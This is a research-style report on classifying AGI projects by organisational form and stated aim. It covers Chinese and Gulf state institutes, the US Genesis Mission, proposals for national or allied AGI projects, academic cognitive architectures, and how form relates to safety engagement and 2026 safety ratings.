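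The manual takes its concept of control from the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies. The evidence for government control of a nonprofit includes whether the government appoints its officers, what its founding documents and contracts require, how much of its money is public, and who bears its financial risk. Heavy public funding alone does not establish control, so a nonprofit that gets nearly all its income from a ministry but decides for itself what to study is not government-controlled.

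For companies, the usual evidence of control is a majority of the votes or the power to choose the board. National accounting rules also include subtler signs, such as special shares with extra rights and dependence on a single dominant customer. A start-up that sold only to an intelligence agency might therefore count as government-controlled even if the agency owned none of it. It would still belong to the business sector, as a public enterprise. In the national accounts, a "public corporation" is a company that a government controls, but GCRI uses the term for any company with publicly traded shares, so anyone combining the two kinds of data has to convert between the definitions.

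The manual treats funding separately. Its rules call for recording both the sector that does the research and the sector that pays for it, and for distinguishing money given to support research from money paid to buy it. An AI survey that borrowed this practice could distinguish a university project with a DARPA grant from a company with a Pentagon contract without calling either governmental.

### Institutes in China and the Gulf

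These rules matter most for a group of research institutes that have become much more prominent since GCRI collected its data. Many of the Chinese ones call themselves "new-type research and development institutions". In 2019 guidance, China's science ministry described these as independent bodies with mixed funding and flexible staffing, and allowed them to register as a public institution, a company or a type of nonprofit whose Chinese name means "people-run". An institute founded by a city government can therefore have a legal status that suggests it is private.

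The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. Universities and companies, including Baidu and Xiaomi, took part. BAAI describes itself as a nonprofit. In 2021 its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, presented very large models and computers as the way to AGI, which is explicit enough to meet GCRI's test. BAAI was already active in 2020 but was not among the 72 projects GCRI listed that year.

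BAAI also shows how hard military links can be to code. In March 2025 the United States put it on a trade blacklist, alleging that it was helping to modernise China's armed forces, and BAAI denied this. Coding the attribute either way would mean relying on the word of a rival government or of BAAI itself, so it is best to record the allegation with its source and leave the attribute unspecified.

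The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is named for its aim. Song-Chun Zhu founded it in 2020 after leaving the University of California, Los Angeles, with support from the city and in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its best-known product is Tong Tong, a simulated small child that it showed to the public in January 2024. Zhu's approach relies on giving an agent its own values and an understanding of cause and effect, and he has been sceptical that large language models lead to general intelligence. BIGAI therefore counts as an AGI project even in a survey that excludes ordinary deep learning.

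Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city helped launch in 2020, builds the InternLM family of language models. In December 2024, its director, Zhou Bowen, and colleagues published a roadmap to "trustworthy AGI", arguing that safety should keep pace with capability.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which the emirate's government created in 2020. TII built and released the Falcon language models, presenting them mainly as useful, open technology for the country and its industries. Unlike the Chinese institutes, it has not declared AGI as its goal. GCRI's exception for deep learning would leave TII off the list, even though it is clearly governmental.

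Zhipu, a Tsinghua spin-off that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is an example of a company with state shareholders. In March 2025 it announced investments from state-backed funds or companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, worth about 1.8 billion yuan in total. Cities usually invest in the hope of gaining jobs and a local industry, and several cities with small stakes cannot easily direct a company together. Unless one public body has gained control, Zhipu remains an ordinary private enterprise in the manual's terms.

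| Organisation | Declared AGI aim | Code under GCRI's rules | Likely sector under the *Frascati Manual* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Yes (2021) | Nonprofit | Government, if the city or the ministry controls its governing council |
| BIGAI | Yes, in its name | Nonprofit | Government, on the same condition; higher education if a university controls it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes (2024) | Government or nonprofit, depending on its registration | Government |
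| TII | No clear declaration | Government, but not counted as an AGI project | Government |
| Zhipu | Yes | Public corporation | Business enterprise |

The last column is based on how these organisations were founded and who supports them. Their charters are better evidence, especially the clauses on who appoints and removes the council and the director, and a surveyor should check these before publishing a count. If all three Chinese institutes proved to be under state control, they alone would equal GCRI's 2020 total for government projects, but GCRI's rules would code at least two of them as nonprofits.

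### Does the United States have a government AGI project?

The strongest candidate for a governmental AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its purpose as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists its fields as energy dominance, discovery science and national security, and does not mention AGI. In an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complained that people reduced the programme to AI when it was AI "for science, for engineering". He said the department deliberately avoided telling its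 physicists that AI was the most important thing in the world.

Much of what the Genesis Mission builds is infrastructure. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a platform meant to connect supercomputers, laboratory instruments and scientific data. Its Model Access Gateway lets researchers choose among existing frontier models and start work without a separate purchase. The government is a customer and distributor of these models, but did not train them.

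The US Department of Energy has begun to sponsor an AI model. Arcee AI (2026), an American company, announced with the department in July that it would train Genesis-Science-1, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone will be able to download. Arcee supplies the computing power, curates the data and does the training. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material, define research tasks and judge the results. The model is meant to carry out long scientific computing jobs, such as updating old Fortran programs or running a set of simulations, and to keep a record that other researchers can inspect. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department hopes its open-model programme will eventually serve fields from biology to high-energy physics. That is a broad aim for a scientific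 tool, but much narrower than a declared aim of matching people at most tasks.

The mission also gives out money. By July 2026 the department had announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, and had allocated $250 million of a planned $293 million. Most were first-phase awards to small teams, and the largest was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects. Zhang reports that Gil denied that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

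OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about eight times the $293 million in awards, although credits probably cost a company less to provide than their stated value. Here AI developers are subsidising a government programme, which reverses the usual link between state and project.

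The change in official vocabulary can mislead surveyors. On 8 October 2026, nine days after the order that told agencies to write "superintelligence" for AI, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described new grants as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Under GCRI's rules, a coder who took the release literally would have to add 18 newly funded American projects to the list, though the programme's purpose had not changed since the spring.

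The same problem affects the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that it will not work as an AI research laboratory, although it sounds like a project to build something. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do about them. It will also examine how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the government is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

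| Body | Does it build AI? | Does it fund AI? | Does it oversee AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | It builds a research platform; a company trains its first model | Yes, through grants for AI in science | No, though its scientists will evaluate the model it sponsors |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | It has announced no grants | Not directly; it coordinates agencies and will advise the president |

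As of November 2026, the United States has no publicly known government AGI project, but the public record is incomplete. Within the Genesis Mission, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, is to concentrate on classified AI development (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). Nothing suggests that this work aims at AGI, but outsiders could not tell if it did.

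### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. The state would fund the developers, buy from them and have some power to direct them, but they would stay private, whereas the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a secret government laboratory.

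Belfield compares three ways to organise a project that might lead to AGI: private companies, a single national government, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks them on seven properties, and the table groups properties with the same ranking.

| Properties | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy; safety | Allied partnership | National project | Private companies |
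| Security against theft | National project | Allied partnership | Private companies |
| Avoiding a hostile race; keeping the peace; preventing misuse | Allied partnership | Private companies | National project |
| Feasibility | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |

He reasons that companies have commercial reasons to hurry and weaker defences against spies than states. A national project could protect its secrets best, but it would concentrate power in one government, which might turn the technology against its own democracy, and it would frighten other countries. If several governments shared decisions, they would have to explain themselves to one another, so a single reckless leader could do less harm. Allies also control things the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese factories that use them.

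The ranks are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an open debate. A simple score shows how much depends on feasibility. Each option gets 1 point for a best rank, 2 for a middle rank and 3 for a worst rank, with feasibility given a weight of *w* and each of the other six properties a weight of 1. The totals are 15 + *w* for private companies, 14 + 2*w* for a national project and 7 + 3*w* for the partnership, and the lowest total wins. The partnership comes first if *w* is below 4, and private companies come first if it is above 4. Ranks are not quantities, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but a reader who thinks that allied governments and rival companies would never agree on such a partnership can accept every other rank and still reject the proposal.

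Belfield's model for a joint AGI project is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies joined at different levels of payment and access, and a private contractor did the work. He admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. He rejects the more popular comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because physicists could share CERN's results with rival countries at little risk, whereas frontier AI has military uses. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

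One of Belfield's reasons for public involvement has weakened since he wrote. He expected the computing for a leading model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, a dangerous bet for even the largest companies, and thought a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state. Anthropic alone has since committed nearly $900 billion, mostly to computing. The commitments are spread over several years and the company may struggle to keep them, but private investors have been willing to back spending on a scale that Belfield expected to require a government. His arguments about legitimacy and misuse do not depend on cost.

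The claim that an allied project would be more peaceful is harder to accept. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China to respond, perhaps by sabotage. Belfield thinks that allies would make the project look less like a bid for domination, but Beijing might see an alliance that included Taiwan's chip industry as a greater threat than an American project.

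In one version of the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If capability and caution are equally important (μ = 1), four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If governments merge them into two blocs and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a strategic one and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 50 per cent again. Belfield argues that an allied project would be far enough ahead to be careful. This would reduce the danger from the leader, but in the version of the model where teams know their own capability, weak teams skimp on safety, and the country left outside would be one of them.

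Other proposals would include everyone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with a ban everywhere else. A successful ban would leave the consortium with no competitors, but it would need inspectors whom every major power trusted. It would also leave nobody able to check the consortium's work by building a rival system. Nick Bostrom had earlier called for international control of AGI research, possibly under the United Nations.

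Organisations like these would be hard to fit into the categories used for existing projects. Belfield's partnership would combine three of GCRI's types (governments, listed companies and private companies), while no project in 2020 had more than two. Under the *Frascati Manual*, a consortium founded by treaty would not be governmental, because international organisations belong to its fifth sector, the rest of the world, even when their laboratories are in a member country.

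## Where do universities, nonprofit institutes and volunteer projects fit?

AGI developers with no investors to satisfy are most likely to be universities, nonprofits or people working on their own. In 2020 these groups accounted for 28 of the 72 projects on GCRI's list. The table sorts the 28 by Fitzgerald and colleagues' size classes, which depend mainly on the approximate number of full-time staff.

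| Form | 5 staff or fewer | 5 to 15 | 15 to 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Nonprofit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No institution | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two academic projects in the last column have since ended, and the nonprofit there was OpenAI.

### One professor, one theory of the mind

The typical academic project of 2020 was a cognitive architecture that one professor had led for many years. John Anderson's ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, works rather like a programming language with a theory of the mind built into it. A researcher describes a task, such as solving a puzzle or controlling an aircraft, partly as a set of if-then rules. When several rules fit the situation, an equation estimates the benefits and drawbacks of each, and ACT-R applies the best one. Other equations determine whether the model can recall a fact,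 and how quickly, based on the context and the model's past use of that fact. The researcher then compares the model's results with those of people doing the same task.

Work on cognitive architectures suits a university. It needs little computing power, a doctoral student can build one model for a thesis, and psychology journals will publish a comparison of the model with human data even if the architecture never leads to AGI.

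Stan Franklin's LIDA, at the University of Memphis, started from global workspace theory, a psychological theory in which specialised processes in the mind compete to broadcast information to all the others. The US Navy had used an earlier version to help assign sailors to jobs. NARS is Pei Wang's project at Temple University in Philadelphia. Its design assumes that a mind never has enough knowledge or computing power, so it treats its conclusions as tentative. Wang suggested in a 2011 interview that NARS might achieve human-level AI by 2021, but it did not.

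Even these small projects are hard to count. Patrick Hammer, a research assistant in Wang's team, wrote a variation on NARS called ANSNA, which Fitzgerald and colleagues listed separately. Counting laboratories instead of programs would have reduced the number of academic projects from 15 to 14.

### The brain simulators

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were far larger. Henry Markram started both at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). Blue Brain, which began in 2005, aimed to build detailed digital simulations of the mouse brain. In 2013 the European Commission committed about $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, and by 2020 the project's website listed 140 participating institutions. Markram led the project at first, but it reorganised after prolonged criticism.

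It is debatable whether the two Lausanne projects were AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted them because a working simulation of a brain would be a computer system with general intelligence. They left out the American BRAIN Initiative and Japan's Brain/MINDS as basic neuroscience. The projects do differ, since the Lausanne projects aimed to simulate a brain and the other two mainly aimed to study one. But a simulated mouse brain would fall far short of any AI company's definition of AGI. If GCRI had left out the Lausanne projects too, no academic project on its list would have had more than about 30 staff, and the two largest AGI projects would have been DeepMind and OpenAI.

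Nonprofits continue work from both simulation projects. EBRAINS, an association in Brussels, maintains the Human Brain Project's data and software. The Open Brain Institute, which opened in 2025, lets researchers run simulations with Blue Brain's models. Both provide tools for neuroscience and do not declare AGI as their aim.

### Nonprofits and hobbyists

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Tokyo nonprofit, wanted to build AGI by copying the overall design of the brain, and hoped to surpass human ability by about 2030. Its leader, Hiroshi Yamakawa, also directed AI research at the media company Dwango, and its supporters included Panasonic, Toshiba and Toyota. GCRI still classified it purely as a nonprofit, because supporting a project does not in itself mean a company runs it.

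Aaron Turner founded the Big Mother project in Britain in 2018 and recruited volunteers in seven countries. He planned a superintelligent machine that all of humanity would own. The project's website gave a timescale of 50 to 100 years, or longer if safety required it. A company with investors could hardly publish such a schedule, but it could more easily raise the money to carry it out.

Five of the six nonprofits stated humanitarian aims, a larger share than for any other form. GCRI left the aims of the sixth, Ben Goertzel's OpenCog, unspecified. The high share is weaker evidence about motives than it appears, because many countries require an organisation to declare a public purpose to gain charitable status.

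The seven projects without an institution were all in the smallest size class. Some had begun at an institution. Brandon Rohrer started the Robot Brain Project at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and continued it on GitHub while working for the robot maker iRobot. In Brazil, Drayker called itself a federation and an embassy, but its founder seemed to be its only public member.

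A project's recorded organisational form can differ from its legal status or its leaders' affiliations. Fairy Tale's company in Dublin ceased to exist in March 2020, before GCRI began collecting data, but its founder carried on and GCRI classified the project as a private company. AIDEUS, an earlier project, had two leaders from universities in Russia and France, but GCRI recorded no institution for it.

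### Why academic projects end

The number of academic projects fell between 2017 and 2020, mainly because their leaders retired or took up other work. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe older examples among the inactive projects. Comirit, which tried to give robots common sense, was Benjamin Johnston's doctoral project in Sydney. Eugene Izhikevich, who had simulated a brain model of roughly human scale, left his research institute in 2009 and went on to run Brain Corp, a robotics company. Projects can also lose their funding. IM-CLEVER, a European project on robots that learn independently, has shown no activity since about 2013, when its EU grant ended.

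When a professor leaves, a university department seldom looks for someone to continue the same theory of the mind, whereas a company normally replaces a departing chief executive. Former students also have more to gain from developing their own ideas. A project can therefore stop while its field, and even its software, carries on. The survey lists DeSTIN, from the University of Tennessee, as inactive, although OpenCog had adopted the software to prepare it for open-source release. It also lists HUMANOBS, whose European grant ended in 2012, as inactive, but its active projects include AERA, which Kristinn Thórisson's group in Reykjavik developed as part of HUMANOBS.

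Academic projects have lost more leaders since 2020. Franklin died in 2023, and John Laird, who led Soar, has retired from the University of Michigan. But the projects that Wang considered "still very active" in February 2026 include ACT-R, AERA and AIXI, all of which GCRI had coded as academic.

### Professors with companies

When a professor also has a company, the coder has to decide whether there is one project or two. GCRI treated Soar and its spin-off SoarTech as one project, both academic and private. It treated NNAISENSE, in Lugano, as purely private, although several of its staff had ties to a Swiss nonprofit research institute. NNAISENSE's co-founder Jürgen Schmidhuber reportedly started the company to stop other firms from poaching his researchers. Both decisions are defensible, since Soar existed long before SoarTech, whereas NNAISENSE was a company from the start. But the cases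 are similar, because SoarTech and NNAISENSE both grew out of public-interest research and kept close links with it.

AIXI is hard to classify because its developer went from a university to a company. Marcus Hutter developed this mathematical theory as an academic, and GCRI classified it under the Australian National University. By 2020, he was on leave from the university and working at DeepMind. GCRI noted that he might have paused his work on AIXI, but any further progress would have come from a Google employee.

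Some projects follow their founders from one institution to another. Leabra moved with Randall O'Reilly from the University of Colorado to the University of California, Davis, and remained an academic project. Laird also moved, and now works on Soar at the Center for Integrated Cognition, part of a nonprofit institute in Ann Arbor. A new survey would therefore probably classify Soar as a nonprofit project, perhaps with a company attached, although the work and its leader have not changed.

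Ben Goertzel's two projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET, are the hardest to separate. SingularityNET, a foundation with a for-profit branch called Singularity Studio, listed the OpenCog Foundation as a partner. Baum's 2017 survey gave SingularityNET's lead country as China, GCRI's recoding of that survey left it unspecified, and the 2020 survey gave it as the Netherlands. SingularityNET raised money in 2017 by selling digital tokens, whose buyers could hope to profit without being shareholders or donors. None of GCRI's six institution types covers token buyers, although they may press for quick results much as shareholders do.

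A researcher could count two projects as one when the same people work on both using the same code, and list each legal body under that project. By this rule, OpenCog and SingularityNET would probably count as one project in 2020, with two nonprofits and a company listed under it. Someone who wants to know how many organisations a regulator must deal with would count them separately.

### Groups that study AGI without building it

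Fitzgerald and colleagues left out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, because both worked on making AGI safe rather than on building it. Including them would have raised the academic total from 15 to 16 and the nonprofit total from six to seven.

Excluding safety groups that build nothing makes sense when counting competitors, but less so when studying influence, because developers may use their methods. Safety research and AI development can also be hard to tell apart. MIRI began in 2000, under another name, to build a self-improving AI. It turned to safety when its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and it now argues publicly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Anthropic also stresses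 safety, but it trains frontier models. A surveyor should therefore classify these groups by whether they are building a general system, regardless of how much they write about safety.

### How much do companies build?

Stanford University's yearly AI Index and the database it draws on, kept by the American research institute Epoch AI, are widely used sources for the share of AI models that comes from companies. The Index's 2025 edition attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60 per cent for 2023. The 2026 edition put the share for 2025 at more than 90 per cent.

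Epoch calls a model notable if it set a new record on a recognised benchmark, has been cited very often, or was historically important or widely used. Epoch links each model to its authors' organisations and gives each organisation a category, such as industry, academia, government or research collective. The AI Index then counts joint work separately. For 2023, the 2024 edition counted 51 models from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from both together. Industry alone produced 59 per cent of these 87 models, but companies took part in 83 per cent.

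The figure for the most recent year may also overstate companies' share, because academic models that become notable through citations can take years to collect them. But this lag is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 90 per cent, given how much more companies can spend on computing.

These figures measure something different from GCRI's. About a fifth of the projects GCRI counted in 2020 were academic, because it counted each project once, whatever its size, and included cognitive architectures even if they had set no records. Epoch's data do not record whether a developer is aiming at AGI. They also have no separate category for nonprofits and class OpenAI as industry.

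Counting papers instead of models gives universities a larger role. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI receives half the paper and half its citations. By this measure the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. But the companies' papers had 119,845 citations, about 78 per paper, while the universities' papers had 78,858, about 22 per paper.

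Universities still do much of the published research, though the companies' papers attract more attention. The sample covers only leading institutions, all its universities are American, and citations don't measure progress towards AGI. Still, papers like these belong to the academic AI research that GCRI's exception for deep learning mostly leaves out.

### Do today's public-interest developers want AGI?

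Several nonprofits and universities now train or study large language models and publish them for anyone to use. Their organisational form makes them look like successors to the projects that GCRI counted, but their stated aims are different.

| Developer | Form | Stated purpose | Declares AGI as its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI, Seattle | Nonprofit | Open AI models and tools for science and other public uses | No |
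| Apertus, Switzerland | Academic | A transparent, multilingual model as public infrastructure | No |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit since 2023; volunteers before | Open research on how large models work | No |
| LawZero, Montréal | Nonprofit | AI that is safe by design | No, but it is a close case |

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in 2014. It publishes its Olmo language models along with their training data and code. Its first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, was sceptical about AGI, and Fitzgerald and colleagues cite him among those who thought its dangers too unlikely or too distant to merit attention.

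EPFL, once the home of Blue Brain, released Apertus in September 2025 with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the training text covered more than 1,000 languages. By most tests Apertus is far more general than a simulated mouse brain. Under GCRI's rules, however, Blue Brain was an AGI project and Apertus is not, because of the same exception.

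In July 2020, while GCRI was collecting its data, volunteers on Discord started EleutherAI to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. If the group had declared AGI as its goal, GCRI would have coded it as having no institution. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023.

LawZero is harder to classify. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. He wants it to speed up research and act as a check on AI agents. LawZero does not present AGI as its aim, so a strict coder would leave it out. But a system that could reason about any scientific question at an expert's level would be AGI under GCRI's definition, which requires reasoning across many domains but not independent action. A coder who reads that definition literally should include LawZero but still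 exclude MIRI, which is not building such a system.

### The nonprofits that do declare AGI

Some nonprofit projects still pursue AGI, including SingularityNET and OpenCog under Goertzel. The Astera Institute, a Californian nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, started a programme called Obelisk that seeks AGI through neuroscience. The Sentient Foundation, backed by cryptocurrency investors, describes itself as a nonprofit working for open-source AGI. Soar also qualifies if a survey includes cognitive architectures, as GCRI's did. The Beijing institutes BAAI and BIGAI qualify by legal form, though the state may well control them.

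The current status of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, Big Mother and WILLIAM is less certain, because a small group can stop work without announcing it. To count each project as active, a surveyor would have to find a public update from the past three years.

These projects differ from the leading companies mainly in resources. OpenAI is the only nonprofit on GCRI's 2020 list that now has a frontier model, and it builds its models through a company it controls.

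## Does form or stated aim predict how a project behaves?

People who classify AGI projects often hope the labels will help predict how the projects behave, especially when safety conflicts with speed or money. GCRI's data from 2020 and the safety ratings and events of 2026 offer ways to test this.

### Why form might matter

The legal argument that form affects behaviour rests on directors' duties. A nonprofit's directors must pursue its purpose, and those of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh its stated benefit, while an ordinary company's directors serve the company and its shareholders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading AI companies, includes an indicator for legal structure. The institute reasons that ordinary for-profit structures may legally compel managers to put shareholders' returns first, even when the risks to society are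 large. In practice the duty is looser, because American courts seldom overrule a board's business decisions. Meta's board, for example, could delay a dangerous model and argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders too.

Investors can put more pressure on a project than the law does. A laboratory that needs another round of funding next year has to show progress this year, while a professor with a permanent post has no such deadline.

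Secrecy also varies with form, since companies have commercial reasons to hide their code and their mistakes. But it is unclear whether secrecy makes projects safer or more dangerous. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that Ben Goertzel favours open-source development, partly because he thinks large corporations concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their favour. Nick Bostrom argues that open code could be more dangerous, because it would give every team the same starting point and so make the race closer.

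The cost of training, by contrast, makes projects more alike. Donations and research grants have not paid for a frontier model, so anyone who wants to build one needs investors or a rich parent company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit company for this reason. If every frontier developer depends on such funding, legal form may matter less among them than among small projects.

Aims might predict conduct too, if intellectualist projects do neglect AGI's dangers, as Fitzgerald and colleagues expected.

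### Engagement with safety in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded projects as active on safety if they had dedicated safety work, moderate if they acknowledged the issue without such work, and dismissive if they argued that the concerns were mistaken. They found 18 active projects, 12 moderate and 4 dismissive, and could not classify the other 38.

The table counts active and moderate projects as engaged and leaves out projects with two forms or several aims. The last column shows what the rate would be if the researchers had judged one engaged project in that row to be unengaged.

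| Group | Engaged | Rate | Rate after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely corporate | 19 of 42 | 45 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Purely academic | 5 of 13 | 38 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Purely nonprofit | 3 of 4 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Purely humanitarian aims | 11 of 20 | 55 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Purely intellectualist aims | 4 of 11 | 36 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Unspecified aims | 7 of 18 | 39 per cent | 33 per cent |

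The high nonprofit rate rests on only four projects: Big Mother, OpenCog, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and WILLIAM. Only WILLIAM showed no engagement. Judging one of the other three as not engaged would lower the rate to 50 per cent. WILLIAM's organisational form is also doubtful, and moving it to the corporate row would raise the nonprofit rate to 100 per cent.

The gap between companies and universities is just as fragile, since one more engaged academic project would have put the academic rate at 46 per cent, slightly above the corporate rate.

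Knowing a project's form or stated aim only slightly improves a guess about whether it is engaged. Of the 59 projects in the first three rows, 27 are engaged and 32 are unengaged, so someone who did not know a project's form would do best to guess "unengaged" every time, and would be right 32 times. Someone who knew the form would do best to guess "engaged" for nonprofits and "unengaged" for the rest, and would be right 34 times. Among the 31 projects with purely humanitarian or purely intellectualist aims, knowing the aim raises the number of correct guesses from 16 to 18. Both gains vanish if one engaged nonprofit and one engaged humanitarian project turn out to be unengaged.

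Organisational form and stated aim overlap, so comparisons based on them are not independent. Of the four engaged projects with purely intellectualist aims, FLOWERS, Leabra and NARS were at least partly academic, and only NNAISENSE was a company.

The threshold for counting as engaged is low. Susaro qualified although it thought the risks implausible if developers built AGI correctly. Among the companies new to the 2020 survey, Brain Simulator II and DeepBrainz discussed long-term dangers thoroughly, while Cerenaut considered only nearer-term problems such as job loss and misinformation. Some of the 38 undetermined projects may have worked on safety without publishing anything.

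The counts support the claim that most companies and most academic projects showed no public engagement with safety, but they are not enough to rank the organisational forms. They are also based on what projects published about safety, which is closer to a stated aim than to conduct.

### Safety ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Each expert gave letter grades for the domains in their own field, and the institute averaged them into a score on a scale where an A is 4.0. Its staff separately marked each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10, against 29 criteria.

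| Developer | Form on 3 June 2026 | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most directors | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | PBC that a nonprofit controls | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a listed company | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | Listed company | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | Listed company | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
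| Alibaba Cloud | Unit of a listed company | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | Unit of SpaceX, a for-profit company | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | Private company | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Private company | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

The two developers with unusual structures, OpenAI and Anthropic, took the top two places. A random ranking of nine companies would put a given pair there one time in 36. But the two are not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took their ideas about safety with them.

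Companies with the same organisational form differ more than companies with different forms. The seven ordinary companies range from 0.33 to 2.01, a spread of 1.68, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ by only 0.27. Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, although Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders hold most of the votes.

The index also counts legal structure as one of four indicators in its governance domain, so a high score for a PBC partly reflects the fact that it is a PBC. Converting the published letter grades to numbers and averaging them without that domain gives roughly 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks by about a quarter. On whistleblowing policy, where marks do not depend on legal form, Google scores almost as high as Anthropic and higher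 than OpenAI.

Disclosure also complicates the ranking. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Companies that disclose more give the experts more to reward, and the institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Companies can also lose credit for disagreeing with the institute, because one indicator records whether they endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence before it is safe, which the institute organised.

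Changes between editions suggest that structure does not explain companies' results. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) without changing its form. OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C and Anthropic's rose from B- to B, although the institute reused its earlier descriptions of both structures. Its description of Anthropic was out of date, because the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board in April 2026. xAI fell from fourth to seventh after SpaceX bought it, but it had also stopped answering the questionnaire.

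The ratings are also out of date. Anthropic's founders gained their majority of the votes in November, and the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition of the index among its recent projects at the start of December. The index covers no universities, government laboratories or independent nonprofits, so it cannot be used to test whether they behave better than companies.

The same developers rank quite differently on other measures. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the 2025 average was 40, with IBM first at 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney last at 14. IBM is an ordinary listed company. Anthropic and OpenAI were in the middle of the ranking with Google, Meta and Amazon.

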